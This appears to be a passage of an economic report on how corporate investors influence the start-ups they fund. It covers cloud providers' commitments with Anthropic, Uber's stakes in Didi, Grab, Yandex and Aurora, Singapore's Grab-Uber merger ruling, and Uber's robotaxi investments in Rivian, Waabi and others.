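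Anthropic has committed to spend far more with cloud companies than those companies paid for their stakes in it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts its minimum commitments at $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay for this capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the clouds deliver it. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option; Amazon 10-Q Lists $18 Billion* (2026), and its $110 billion contract runs to April 2036. A profit margin of about 16% on that contract would recover Amazon's investment, and Amazon would still own the shares. Amazon would have earned some of this profit without the stake, because Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing from someone.

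Suppliers also finance Anthropic in other ways. Google has an option to buy $10 billion of shares, and Rijo reports that it can tie another $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, a chip company, is involved in $42 billion of notes that fund Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic drew the whole amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

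Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. He estimates its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the three big cloud companies account for about a third. Anthropic can refuse an investor's terms more easily than it could in 2023, but it has also promised to spend about six times the cash it holds.

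### Which kinds of control lasted

Google and Amazon had no votes in Anthropic, and Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI were mostly the protections any large financial investor would want, so the cloud companies' influence did not come mainly from voting power. The size of their shareholdings would not have revealed most of what the authorities found. The inquiries provide the best support for Rikap's argument that control can exist without ownership.

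Exclusive supply of computing was cloud companies' strongest channel of influence over AI developers, and it has weakened the most. It worked on OpenAI because OpenAI had one supplier. Once OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft would provide, and could raise money from others, Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for large purchase commitments. Anthropic avoided the problem by using Amazon and Google from early on. Under the newer commitments, a developer may buy from anyone but must pay each cloud for the capacity it has reserved. If a rival cloud cut its prices by a third, Anthropic could give it new work but would struggle to move its existing work.

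Anthropic has come to depend more on cloud companies for customers. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud company that runs a marketplace can see which models its customers choose, and it sells its own models there too. Anthropic has some protection because the marketplaces belong to competing companies, so a company that treated Anthropic badly could lose customers to the others.

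The FTC's study documents the flow of information to cloud partners better than any other channel, and there is no evidence that this flow has stopped. Anthropic's listing has reduced the partners' advantage in one respect, because every shareholder can now see revenue that only its partners used to see. Knowledge of how the models work and what chips the next ones will need remains private.

Neither the FTC nor the CMA measured how cloud companies' stakes in AI developers affected competition. The FTC had no evidence from rivals, and the CMA stopped once it found that it had no merger to review. Their documents show that investors held certain rights and sometimes used them, but cannot establish that customers paid more or that another developer failed as a result. Data on shareholdings alone would not show whether investors had or used those rights.

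The inquiries may still have changed behaviour. While the authorities were watching, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board and loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and the CMA then cited both changes in its decision. OpenAI's need for computing would probably have ended the exclusivity anyway, but Microsoft had no similar commercial reason to give up the observer seat.

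OpenAI and Anthropic are the developers best placed to resist an investor, because every large cloud company wants them as customers. A start-up with 20 employees and one cloud contract has much less bargaining power. Both authorities chose the largest and best-known deals, so nobody has yet compelled the platforms to disclose the terms they offer to the thousands of smaller companies they fund.

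## Uber's stakes and self-driving unit, 2013 to 2023

The terms of most venture stakes stay private, but a trade-secret trial, a merger inquiry in Singapore and Uber's 2019 stock-market listing made many of Uber's public. Between 2013 and 2023, Uber took money from Google, swapped three regional businesses for shares in local competitors, and transferred its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora, also for shares. Enough time has passed to compare each stake with its owner's eventual market position.

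### Google's investment in Uber

Google Ventures invested $258 million in Uber in August 2013, at a valuation of $3.7 billion according to PitchBook, and received about 7% of the company. Wang estimates that the investment was about seventeen times the size of the average stake Google Ventures took in 2021. David Drummond, Google's chief lawyer, joined Uber's board.

Google and Uber looked like complements because Google was developing self-driving cars, Uber ran a ride-hailing service, and neither was in the other's business. In Hellmann's model, a start-up welcomes investment from a company whose business complements its own.

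But the fit lasted less than two years. In early 2015 the press reported that Google might start its own ride-hailing service, just as Uber announced a self-driving laboratory in Pittsburgh. 9to5Google attributes Drummond's departure from Uber's board in 2016 to this growing competition. Google's self-driving project became a separate Alphabet company, Waymo, in December 2016.

For about a year and a half, an executive of a likely competitor sat on Uber's board. There is no public evidence that Google used the seat to copy Uber, the danger Masulis and Nahata describe. Google had started its self-driving project in 2009, four years before it invested in Uber. The seat also didn't stop Uber from developing self-driving cars, so if Google hoped its stake would keep Uber as a customer for its own cars, it was unsuccessful.

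### Otto and the trade-secret suit

The later dispute centred on secrets belonging to Google, an investor in Uber. Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving project, left in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber bought Otto that August for shares that the press valued at about $680 million, most of them conditional on the team's results, and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work.

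Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left, including designs for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo had become suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email with a drawing of an Otto circuit board that resembled its own. Levandowski refused to testify, and Uber fired him in May 2017. Waymo at one stage sought about $1.9 billion for the alleged theft.

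The trial opened in February 2018, and the companies settled after four days of testimony. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Most reports put the payment at $245 million, which assumes that Uber was worth $72 billion. A few weeks earlier, the Japanese investor SoftBank had bought most of its Uber shares from existing holders at a price that valued the company at $48 billion. At that price the settlement was worth about $163 million.

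Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Google had also won an arbitration award of about $179 million against him, and he argued that Uber had promised to cover such costs. A court approved his confidential settlement with Uber in May 2022.

Models of passive stakes predict that an investor will go easier on a company it partly owns. That effect is weak when the stake is small, as in Waymo's suit against Uber. Alphabet owned about 5% of Uber, so if Waymo had won the full $1.9 billion, Alphabet would have lost less than $100 million of it through its Uber shares. Another Alphabet fund, CapitalG, led a $1 billion investment in Uber's American competitor Lyft in October 2017, while the suit was pending.

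Alphabet's stake did very well as a financial investment. According to PitchBook, it amounted to 5.2% of Uber just before the listing. Fortune's *Term Sheet* (2019) reports that SoftBank's 222 million shares made up 16.3%, which implies that Uber had about 1.36 billion shares and Alphabet about 71 million. Alphabet's shares were worth $3.2 billion at the listing price of $45, roughly twelve times the 2013 investment, although some of them came from the settlement. Google also remained a supplier to Uber, which paid it about $58 million for maps in the three years to 2018.

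None of this gave Google a position in ride-hailing, which it later had to build through Waymo. Uber came to treat Google, its shareholder, as a leading threat. Fortune counted 20 mentions of Waymo and six of Lyft in Uber's listing prospectus.

### Shares in exchange for leaving a market

Uber acquired its stakes in competitors by trading away its businesses in markets where it was losing. In China, it was spending about $1 billion a year on a subsidy war with Didi. It exchanged that business for Didi shares in August 2016, and later made similar deals with the Russian internet company Yandex and with Grab, which operates across South-East Asia.

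| | Didi | Yandex's taxi business | Grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Uber gave up | China, August 2016 | Russia and five neighbouring countries, February 2018 | Eight South-East Asian countries, March 2018 |
| Cash that Uber added | None | $225 million | None |
| Stake at the time of the deal | 17.7%, with 5.89% of the votes | About 37% | 27.5% |
| Stake at Uber's 2019 listing | About 15% | About 38% | About 23% |
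| Seat on the board by 2019 | No | Yes | Yes |

Didi also invested $1 billion in Uber, so the two companies owned part of each other. They had announced that their chief executives would join each other's boards, but by 2019 Uber had no seat on Didi's board.

The contracts restricted Uber much more than its partners. According to a Reuters commentary carried by Zawya, Uber agreed not to compete in South-East Asia until 2023, or for a year after selling all of its Grab shares, and for longer in Russia and its neighbours. The partners could compete with Uber anywhere else. Didi did so by buying the Brazilian ride-hailing company 99 in 2018. It also gave up Uber share options that would have limited its investments outside Asia.

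These stakes therefore gave Uber a share of the profits in markets it could no longer serve, but not a foothold, which would have been closer to a right to return. In its draft listing document, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2019), Uber described itself as taking part in these regions "solely through our minority-owned affiliates". With Yandex, the option to buy belonged to Yandex rather than Uber. In 2021 Yandex paid $1 billion for some of Uber's interests and obtained an option over the rest, which it bought for $702.5 million in 2023.

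The 2021 sale included Uber's share of Yandex's self-driving car business, which it had acquired incidentally along with the taxi business. The team that built the cars later left Russia and renamed itself Avride. Uber has since invested in Avride.

The three stakes had mixed results as investments. Uber valued them together at more than $11.5 billion in its draft prospectus. The $3.7 billion profit Uber reported for the first quarter of 2018 included a $3.2 billion gain from handing over its Russian and South-East Asian businesses (Uber, 2019). But Didi's shares fell heavily after it listed in New York in June 2021 and Chinese regulators ordered its app out of the country's app stores. Uber recorded a $3.2 billion loss on its Didi shares in the third quarter of that year alone (Uber, 2021).

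### What Singapore's regulator found

The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) investigated the Grab deal in more depth than anyone has investigated Uber's other stakes. Singapore does not require companies to report mergers in advance. After press rumours of a deal, CCCS wrote to Uber and Grab on 9 March 2018 to explain its powers. They signed and completed the deal on 26 March, Singapore time, and immediately began moving Uber's drivers, riders and data to Grab.

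The central question was whether Uber would have left South-East Asia without the deal. Uber argued that it had already made an irreversible decision to leave, but it also told CCCS that its board had never formally decided to go "no matter what". According to CCCS's *Notice of Infringement Decision* (2018), neither company's board papers on the deal discussed an Uber exit without it. In Grab's forecasts for a future without the deal, Uber kept competing until at least 2021. CCCS also pointed out that Grab would hardly have given up 27.5% of its shares to remove a competitor that was about to leave without compensation.

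CCCS concluded that Uber would have stayed until it found another buyer or partner. Uber already had one candidate in ComfortDelGro, Singapore's largest taxi company, which it had been working with since January 2018. Authorities can rarely use a company's private forecasts, as CCCS could here, to estimate what would have happened without a deal.

CCCS measured market shares by the number of booked rides each company matched. It left out taxis hailed in the street and published the shares as ranges to protect business secrets.

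| Quarter | Grab | Uber | ComfortDelGro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2013 | 0–10% | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| First quarter of 2015 | 10–20% | 0–10% | 70–80% |
| First quarter of 2016 | 20–30% | 10–20% | 50–60% |
| First quarter of 2017 | 40–50% | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| First quarter of 2018 | 50–60% | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Second quarter of 2018 | 70–80% | 0–10% | 10–20% |

Grab's monthly rides rose by 30% to 40% after Uber closed, while the taxi companies saw no similar increase, so most of Uber's riders had evidently gone to Grab. Grab's share was still 40% to 50% with street hails included.

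CCCS also found that the average fare, after discounts, rose by 10% to 15% between March and July 2018. In April it had ordered Grab to keep its pricing algorithm and commission rates unchanged, so cutting discounts was the obvious way to raise fares. Grab replied that it had begun to cut discounts before the deal because both companies were losing money. CCCS answered that discounts per trip fell more in the four months after the deal than in the three months before it. The periods differ in length, and CCCS blacked out the amounts, so outsiders can't check whether discounts also fell faster per month.

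A second estimate comes from Grab's own forecasts of how much money it would need with and without the deal. The real figures are secret, but a hypothetical example shows the method. Suppose Grab expected to provide 150 million trips and to spend S$400 million on discounts if Uber stayed, or S$100 million if Uber left. The discount would fall from about S$2.67 a trip to S$0.67, so a rider who had been paying S$10 would pay S$12. Using the real figures, CCCS estimated that fares would be 20% to 30% higher on average until 2021.

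This estimate deals with the objection that fares had to rise anyway, because Grab would have planned for that in both forecasts. But CCCS assumed that the money would go on discounts to riders and bonuses to drivers, and then treated all of it as a reduction in fares. If Grab planned to cut drivers' bonuses too, drivers would bear some of the cost, and fares would rise by less than CCCS estimated.

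The companies' consultants, Charles River Associates, tried to show that the merger put little upward pressure on prices. Their test takes the share of customers leaving one company who would switch to the other, and multiplies it by the other company's profit margin. If half of the riders who left Uber went to Grab, and Grab earned a 20% margin on them, the pressure would be 10% of the fare. But both companies lost money in Singapore, so the test could not have shown any pressure at their actual margins. The consultants instead calculated how high margins would have to rise for the pressure to reach 10%, and thought such a rise unlikely. CCCS objected that their survey understated switching between Uber and Grab, that the 10% threshold was arbitrary, and that the test ignored drivers, who would also switch.

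### The fines and the remedies

CCCS fined Uber about S$6.6 million and Grab about S$6.4 million, which Meyer (2018) puts at US$9.5 million in total. The companies had expected a penalty, since their purchase agreement specified how they would split any fine from a competition authority. Uber's gain from its Russian and South-East Asian deals was several hundred times its fine. Singapore was only one of the eight countries in the Grab deal, but a fine of this size would have deterred few companies from a similar deal.

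The directions in CCCS's *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018) were mainly meant to help a new competitor enter:

- Grab had to end exclusive arrangements with drivers and taxi fleets.
- Grab had to keep its pricing algorithm and drivers' commission rates as they were before the deal, but it remained free to decide how many discounts to offer.
- Uber had to sell its car-rental company, Lion City Rentals, or its vehicles, to any competitor that made a reasonable offer at fair market value, and could not sell them to Grab without permission.
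- An independent trustee would monitor both companies.
- The rules would lapse if a competitor that left its drivers free to use other apps matched at least 30% of rides for six months in a row.

The rule on exclusivity was meant to let drivers work for more than one platform. Riders can easily open another app, but a new company also needs drivers, and Grab had tied many of them to itself. A trustee found that both companies had breached the interim orders during the inquiry. Uber had passed operating data to Grab in June or July 2018, and Grab had signed new drivers on exclusive terms.

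CCCS did not try to bring Uber back, because the companies had made that practically impossible. It also did not order Uber to sell its Grab shares. In *Our Decision to Appeal the Consumer & Competition Commission of Singapore Decision* (2018), Uber said it accepted the remedies, which were almost the same as those it and Grab had offered, but disputed the finding that the deal had harmed competition. An appeal board dismissed Uber's case in December 2020 (CCCS, 2021).

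### Why the Grab deal says little about the stake

On 26 March 2018 Uber agreed to leave the market, hand over its data, stay out for years and take a 27.5% stake in Grab. Fares rose afterwards, but the rise cannot be attributed to the stake. Separating the effect of the stake from the effect of Uber's exit would also require knowing what fares would have been if Uber had left without a stake, or taken a stake and stayed, and neither happened.

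| | Uber owns no Grab shares | Uber owns 27.5% of Grab |
|---|---|---|
| Uber operates in Singapore | Before March 2018 | Never happened |
| Uber has left Singapore | Never happened | After March 2018 |

The effect of the stake is the difference between the two columns within a row. If Grab had paid cash, riders would have lost the same competitor, and fares would probably have risen by about as much. If Uber had bought 27.5% of Grab and kept operating, fares might have risen a little, as the models of passive stakes predict. CCCS compared the top left of the table with the bottom right, which is the correct comparison for judging a merger but combines the effect of the stake with the effect of losing a competitor.

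The shares may also have made Uber's exit possible. Grab was losing money, and shares let it buy Uber's business without spending cash it needed for discounts. If Grab had had to pay cash, Uber might have stayed longer or sold to someone else. A payment method that makes it easier to buy a competitor can harm customers even if the stake has no effect after the deal.

SoftBank was Uber's largest shareholder, with 16.3%, and also owned large stakes in Grab and Didi. A shareholder in both sides of a price war would benefit from ending it, and in January 2018 a SoftBank executive publicly urged Uber to concentrate on other regions. Uber's exit may owe as much to SoftBank's stakes as to the stake Uber received.

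In the Singapore case, Uber's stake in Grab mattered most directly in the rental-car market. Few Singaporean drivers can afford a car, so a new ride-hailing company needs access to rental fleets. Lion City Rentals, which Uber kept, had 14,000 vehicles, according to Manila Bulletin (2018). Because Uber owned 27.5% of Grab, CCCS counted these vehicles with those of Grab and its partners. Together they made up 50% to 60% of the rental cars for private-hire drivers.

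Uber had a financial reason to keep these cars from Grab's competitors. If a new company used the fleet to take S$40 million of profit from Grab, Uber would lose S$11 million on its Grab shares, so it would accept up to S$11 million less from another buyer. The purchase agreement also let Grab ask Uber not to sell the fleet to certain buyers. This is a plausible case of a stake helping to deny rivals a supply they need, although the contract would have had the same effect without any shares.

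Latin America comes closer to the missing top-right box. Uber owned about 15% of Didi when Didi entered Brazil and Mexico in 2018, and Uber kept competing there. For every dollar of profit that Uber took from Didi, it lost about 15 cents on its Didi shares, so it had only a weak reason to hold back. According to the Reuters commentary, there was no sign that either company was backing off. Nobody seems to have compared fares there with those in similar markets, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

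### Uber's self-driving unit

Uber started its self-driving work in February 2015 through a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Within months it had hired about 40 people from the university's robotics centre, including senior researchers. It later gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and fellowships. Rikap lists this kind of hiring among the platforms' channels of control, but it gave Uber its own laboratory and no lasting control over the university.

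The unit, which Uber later named the Advanced Technologies Group, began carrying passengers in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber's research costs for self-driving and related projects rose from $230 million in 2016 to $457 million in 2018.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the unit's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software kept reclassifying her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. The investigators named the driver's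 inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, ended its Arizona operation and closed the truck programme it had acquired by buying Otto. Arizona prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

In April 2019, a few weeks before Uber went public, Toyota, its parts supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit. Toyota and Denso supplied $667 million and SoftBank $333 million. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, so the three received about 14%. Uber was now the majority owner of a start-up that had corporate investors of its own. At the unit's 2018 rate of spending, the $1 billion would have lasted a little over two years.

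### The Aurora stake

In December 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand for rides, Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, a start-up led by Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project. Uber received Aurora shares in exchange and invested $400 million in the company, which together gave it a stake of about 26%. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, joined Aurora's board. Press reports valued the unit at about $4 billion in the deal, 45% less than its valuation when investors bought shares in it 20 months earlier.

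Uber had in effect paid Aurora to take over an expensive research project while keeping a share of any gains. After Aurora went public in November 2021, the value of Uber's roughly 300 million shares in the company swung widely.

| End of year | Aurora's share price | Value of 300 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $11.26 | $3.4 billion |
| 2022 | $1.21 | $0.36 billion |
| 2023 | $4.37 | $1.3 billion |

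At the end of 2022 the stake was worth less than the $400 million in cash that Uber had added to the deal. A year later it was worth about three times that, still much less than the reported value of the unit and the cash combined. But Uber had also avoided several hundred million dollars a year in research costs, which a fair account of the deal should include.

Uber's stake in Aurora gave it more influence than most venture investments do. Uber was a large shareholder with a board seat, and Aurora would presumably need a ride-hailing network for its passenger cars. In early 2021 Aurora agreed with Toyota and Denso to develop a self-driving version of Toyota's Sienna minivan, which it planned to offer through networks such as Uber's.

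Aurora, however, decided to launch trucks first and put off the passenger service. Motorway driving is simpler than city driving in some respects, and long-distance freight was short of drivers. Uber could not have overruled Aurora's founders, whose shares carried ten votes each, and there is no evidence that it tried. Aurora's trucks began carrying loads for Uber Freight in Texas in December 2021, with safety drivers on board. Uber's stake and the earlier relationship may have helped Uber Freight become an early customer, but other freight companies without comparable stakes were also working with Aurora.

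Aurora had put no robotaxis on Uber's app by the end of 2023. The first ones came from Motional, a joint venture of Hyundai and the parts supplier Aptiv. Motional began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in December 2022, with safety drivers in the cars. In October 2023 Uber riders in Phoenix gained access to Waymo's cars, which had nobody at the wheel. Uber owned no shares in Motional or Waymo and offered their cars through commercial agreements. In 2024 it nevertheless began buying stakes in other self-driving developers.

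## Uber's investments in autonomous-vehicle companies, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, Uber invested in many self-driving developers and carmakers, and most of the deals included a plan to put their cars on Uber's app. Uber makes its money by taking a share of what riders pay drivers, and it would get no share of the fares if riders booked driverless cars without it.

### Nine deals

The table gives the terms that the companies announced.

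| Company | Date | Uber's money | Vehicles planned | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide | May 2025 | $100m, on top of an earlier stake | At least 1,200 in the Middle East | Launches in 15 more cities over five years |
| Wayve | August 2024, February 2026 | Undisclosed sum, then up to $300m | No number announced | The $300m depends on robotaxi launches |
| Waabi | January 2026 | Up to $250m | 25,000 or more | Paid by milestones; robotaxis only on Uber |
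| Avride | October 2025 | Up to $375m together with Avride's parent, Nebius | Up to 500 in Dallas | Includes commercial commitments as well as shares |
| Nuro | July 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Shared with Lucid | Nuro's software drives Lucid's cars |
| Lucid | July 2025, April 2026 | $500m in two parts | At least 35,000 | Robotaxis only on Uber |
| Rivian | March 2026 | Up to $1.25bn | 10,000, with an option on 40,000 | Paid by milestones; limits on sales to Uber's competitors |
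| Pony.ai | May 2025 | None announced with the partnership | No number announced | Launches in the Middle East first |
| Atoms | March 2026 | No sum in the first reports | None | Press reports of Uber's backing |

WeRide and Pony.ai are Chinese robotaxi developers, Wayve is British and Waabi is Canadian. Lucid and Rivian make electric cars. Uber has invested in Avride twice, the first time when it was Yandex's self-driving team. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, was chief scientist of Uber's self-driving unit. Atoms is the robotics company of Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber and ran it until 2017. In June 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Uber was discussing ways to help Kalanick buy Pony.ai's American arm.

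The Pony.ai agreement is better understood as a partnership than as a stake. Uber has similar contracts with Waymo, Motional, Baidu, Momenta, May Mobility and Volkswagen, whose cars appear, or will appear, on its app. Uber's exclusive deals are not always with companies in which it owns shares. Waymo agreed to offer its cars in Austin and Atlanta only through Uber, although Uber owns none of Waymo. Uber does own shares in WeRide, which still runs its own app.

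The *Financial Times* estimated in April 2026 that Uber had committed about $2.5 billion to shares and about $7.5 billion to buying vehicles. Uber's stakes in WeRide, Wayve, Waabi, Lucid and Rivian total up to $2.4 billion, but it would pay $1.5 billion of that only if the developers met their targets.

In August 2026 Uber announced a plan involving more than $10 billion and 120,000 vehicles. The figures for Rivian (50,000), Lucid (35,000) and Waabi (25,000) add up to 110,000, so the total probably includes cars that Uber has only an option to buy. If the whole $10 billion went on cars, that would be about $83,000 each. But Uber's agreements usually allow "fleet partners", companies that own and maintain cars for others, to buy the vehicles instead, so these partners may pay part of the cost.

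### The Rivian contract

Rivian's deal is the largest of the nine, and outsiders can check its terms because Rivian's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, summarises the contracts. The cars are robotaxi versions of Rivian's R2 with a "Level 4" system, which drives without human help within set areas or conditions. *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* (Chapman, 2026) reports that service should begin in San Francisco and Miami in 2028. According to The Next Web's *Uber and Rivian strike $1.25bn robotaxi deal*, the companies plan to reach 25 cities by 2031, and the option on 40,000 more cars is only a right to negotiate, starting in 2030.

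Dividing $1.25 billion by 50,000 vehicles gives $25,000 of equity per vehicle. This isn't a subsidy of that amount, because Uber receives shares for its money and pays for the cars separately. The ratio also moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Equity Uber pays | Vehicles bought | Equity per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250m | 50,000 | $25,000 |
| $1,250m | 10,000 | $125,000 |
| $300m | 10,000 | $30,000 |

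Uber owes Rivian the first $300 million once regulators approve the deal and it closes. The other $950 million depends on four milestones, some of which require Rivian to prove the quality of its self-driving system. In its first-quarter results, Rivian (2026) said it expected the $300 million by the end of June and another $250 million later in the year. That would leave $700 million tied to later milestones.

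The milestones protect Uber in the way that funding rounds protect a venture fund. If Rivian's system never works, Uber loses at most the value of the shares it has already bought. But if the system works, Uber gets no discount on later shares, because it pays the average market price over the 30 trading days before Rivian reaches each milestone. If Rivian's share price rose from $15 to $30 as it proved its system, the $950 million would buy about 32 million shares instead of 63 million, and Uber would gain from the rise only on the shares it already held.

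Rivian gets new money at the full market price from an investor that has also promised to buy its cars. The drawback is that each payment arrives after the work that earns it, so Rivian has to find the money for engineers and test cars first. Along with the deal, Rivian dropped its forecast of a positive adjusted EBITDA (roughly, profit before interest, tax and depreciation) in 2027, because it would spend more on autonomy. Fortune (2026) suggests that Uber's cash and orders are helping to finance that spending. The large supply of cars Uber has reserved does not yet exist. Fortune points out that Rivian only "intends to develop" a Level 4 system and apparently still has to buy the tooling for the cars.

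According to the filing, Rivian may not sell vehicles with its Level 4 system to any "Uber Direct Competitor" for an unspecified period. In each city where the two companies launch, Uber also gets a head start before Rivian may supply a competitor there. These terms are more specific than press reports, which describe the cars as exclusive to Uber. The filing mentions no ban on selling self-driving cars to private owners, who may turn out to be the larger market.

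In return, Uber promises to buy a minimum number of vehicles and to pay licence fees for the software. The contract runs for ten years, and a "most favoured nation" clause ties Uber's price for a set number of vehicles to what other customers pay. Either company can leave the contract if one of its direct competitors takes over the other. For example, if Alphabet, which owns Waymo, bought Rivian, Uber could stop buying the robotaxis.

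Uber paid the market price for its Rivian shares, so Rivian's reward for the exclusivity must come from the guaranteed orders. How generous that reward is depends on the minimum number of orders, which the public summary omits. Rivian does not seem to have been desperate, since it is a listed company worth about $21.8 billion and can sell shares to anyone.

The shares themselves give Uber little power over Rivian. At that market value, $300 million buys about 1.4% of the company, and the full $1.25 billion would buy about 5%. Uber can also take "pre-funded warrants", which are rights to shares that it has paid for almost in full but does not yet hold. These carry no votes until Uber converts them. The contract also lets Uber ask Rivian to register its shares for sale to the public, a right that is more useful to an investor planning to sell than to one seeking lasting influence.

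### What developers get from Uber

Uber had 215 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, who made 4.1 billion trips and orders, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). These users give robotaxi developers a ready supply of riders. A robotaxi needs many riders because most of its costs are the same whether it is busy or idle.

Suppose a car costs $150 a day to own, insure and maintain, and each trip brings in a $15 fare and uses $3 of electricity and cleaning. A developer whose own app finds 12 riders a day loses $6 a day on the car. If Uber finds 20 riders and keeps 20% of each fare, the developer makes a profit of $30 a day. The developer is better off with Uber until its own app can find 15 riders a day, three-quarters as many as Uber. An unknown company entering a new city would take Uber's offer, but one that local people already know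 might not.

Uber's human drivers also help developers meet peak demand by taking trips that the robotaxis can't. Demand for rides jumps on Saturday nights and when it rains. A developer working alone must either buy enough cars for the busiest hour, leaving many parked at quieter times, or keep riders waiting.

In February 2026 Uber began selling developers other services through a division called Uber Autonomous Solutions. These include driving data, mapping, help with regulators, financing, insurance, car cleaning and charging, and remote assistance, in which a person at a desk helps a stuck car. Developers that buy all these services can concentrate on their software, but they would have to replace much of their operation if they left Uber. This makes the division Uber's closest equivalent to a cloud contract.

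Uber differs from the cloud companies in two important ways, though. It has not built its own self-driving system since 2020, so it has much less use for a partner's technical secrets than Microsoft or Google does. And many other firms could provide the remote assistants and depots, whereas few can supply computing on the scale that OpenAI needs.

Uber can see how each developer's cars perform in the same city, how riders rate them and what riders will pay, while each developer sees only its own trips. Uber also decides which car to send. If it sent the best trips to the companies in which it owns shares, the others would find this hard to prove. No public evidence shows that Uber does this.

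Most of the start-ups had other sources of money. Waabi raised $750 million from other investors alongside Uber's $250 million, and Wayve raised $1.2 billion from others alongside Uber's conditional $300 million. A developer that can raise three or four times as much elsewhere can probably refuse Uber's terms if it dislikes them.

### Serve Robotics loses its largest source of growth

Serve Robotics makes small robots that deliver meals along the pavement. It separated from Uber in 2021, with Uber as a shareholder, and Uber's delivery service, Uber Eats, became its anchor customer. In August 2026 the press reported a "breakup" between the two companies. This case should show whether Uber can make a start-up it partly owns prosper or fail by sending it orders or withholding them.

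In its second-quarter release, Serve Robotics (2026) cut its revenue forecast for the year from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million, and blamed lower delivery volume from Uber Eats. On the earnings call, Serve Robotics (2026) said that deliveries through Uber fell in the second quarter after growing for 17 quarters in a row. The chief executive, Ali Kashani, attributed the drop mostly to changes in how the two companies' systems worked together, and described "differing views" on matters such as who coordinates the robots. Serve did not expect to renew its contract with Uber in early 2027 unless the arrangement improved.

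Serve had not ended its business with Uber when the reports appeared, and it remained open to a new agreement. But Uber disclosed the day after the call that it had sold its entire stake in Serve, according to Axios' *Serve Robotics plots new strategy after breakup with Uber Eats* (2026).

Almost all of the financial damage was to future revenue. Serve's revenue was $6.2 million in the first half of the year, so its old forecast implied nearly $20 million in the second half, and its new one implied $3 million to $4 million. Kashani told investors that Uber accounted for a limited share of second-quarter revenue. Sanders (2026) reports in *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS* that third-quarter revenue was $2.83 million. That is 13% less than in the second quarter, but it already brings the year's total to about $9 million.

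Serve had nevertheless built its business around growth that depended on Uber. It has deployed more than 2,000 robots, but only 792 were making deliveries on an average day in the second quarter. It lost $64 million that quarter and relies on money from shareholders, who had presumably counted on the growth too. A customer can badly hurt a start-up, without breaking any promise, by ordering less than the start-up expected.

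The case is much weaker evidence that Uber controlled Serve. Serve also delivered for DoorDash, Uber Eats' main American competitor, throughout this period, and its revenue from DoorDash grew by nearly 50% in the quarter when Uber's volume fell. Within two weeks of the call, it had also signed up Grubhub. Working with several platforms limited the harm to Serve. It also had $240 million in cash and securities, which many start-ups in its position would not have. All of this is Serve's account of the dispute, and Uber may have found that the robots were not worth using more often.

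### Waymo, Tesla and the partners with other outlets

Uber needs the best autonomous-vehicle developers more than they need Uber, and Waymo is the clearest example. Waymo joined Uber's app in Phoenix in 2023, then gave Uber the exclusive right to offer its cars in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber also arranged the cleaning and maintenance. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo's Phoenix cars were no longer on Uber's app by June 2026. Riders there can still use Waymo's own app.

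A month later, news came that Waymo will offer rides on its own app in the other two cities, Austin and Atlanta, from January 2028 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). The contract should run until May 2028, and Waymo is considering leaving Uber altogether at that point, according to Huang (2026) in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*. Begeek's *Waymo veut prendre ses distances avec Uber* (2026) traces the story to the *Financial Times*.

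In November, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called getting a Waymo through Uber a "crapshoot", because a rider who wants one may be sent a human driver instead (Slashdot, *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly*, 2026). Mixing autonomous cars with human drivers helps an unknown developer fill its cars, but it is a nuisance for a developer whose cars riders ask for by name.

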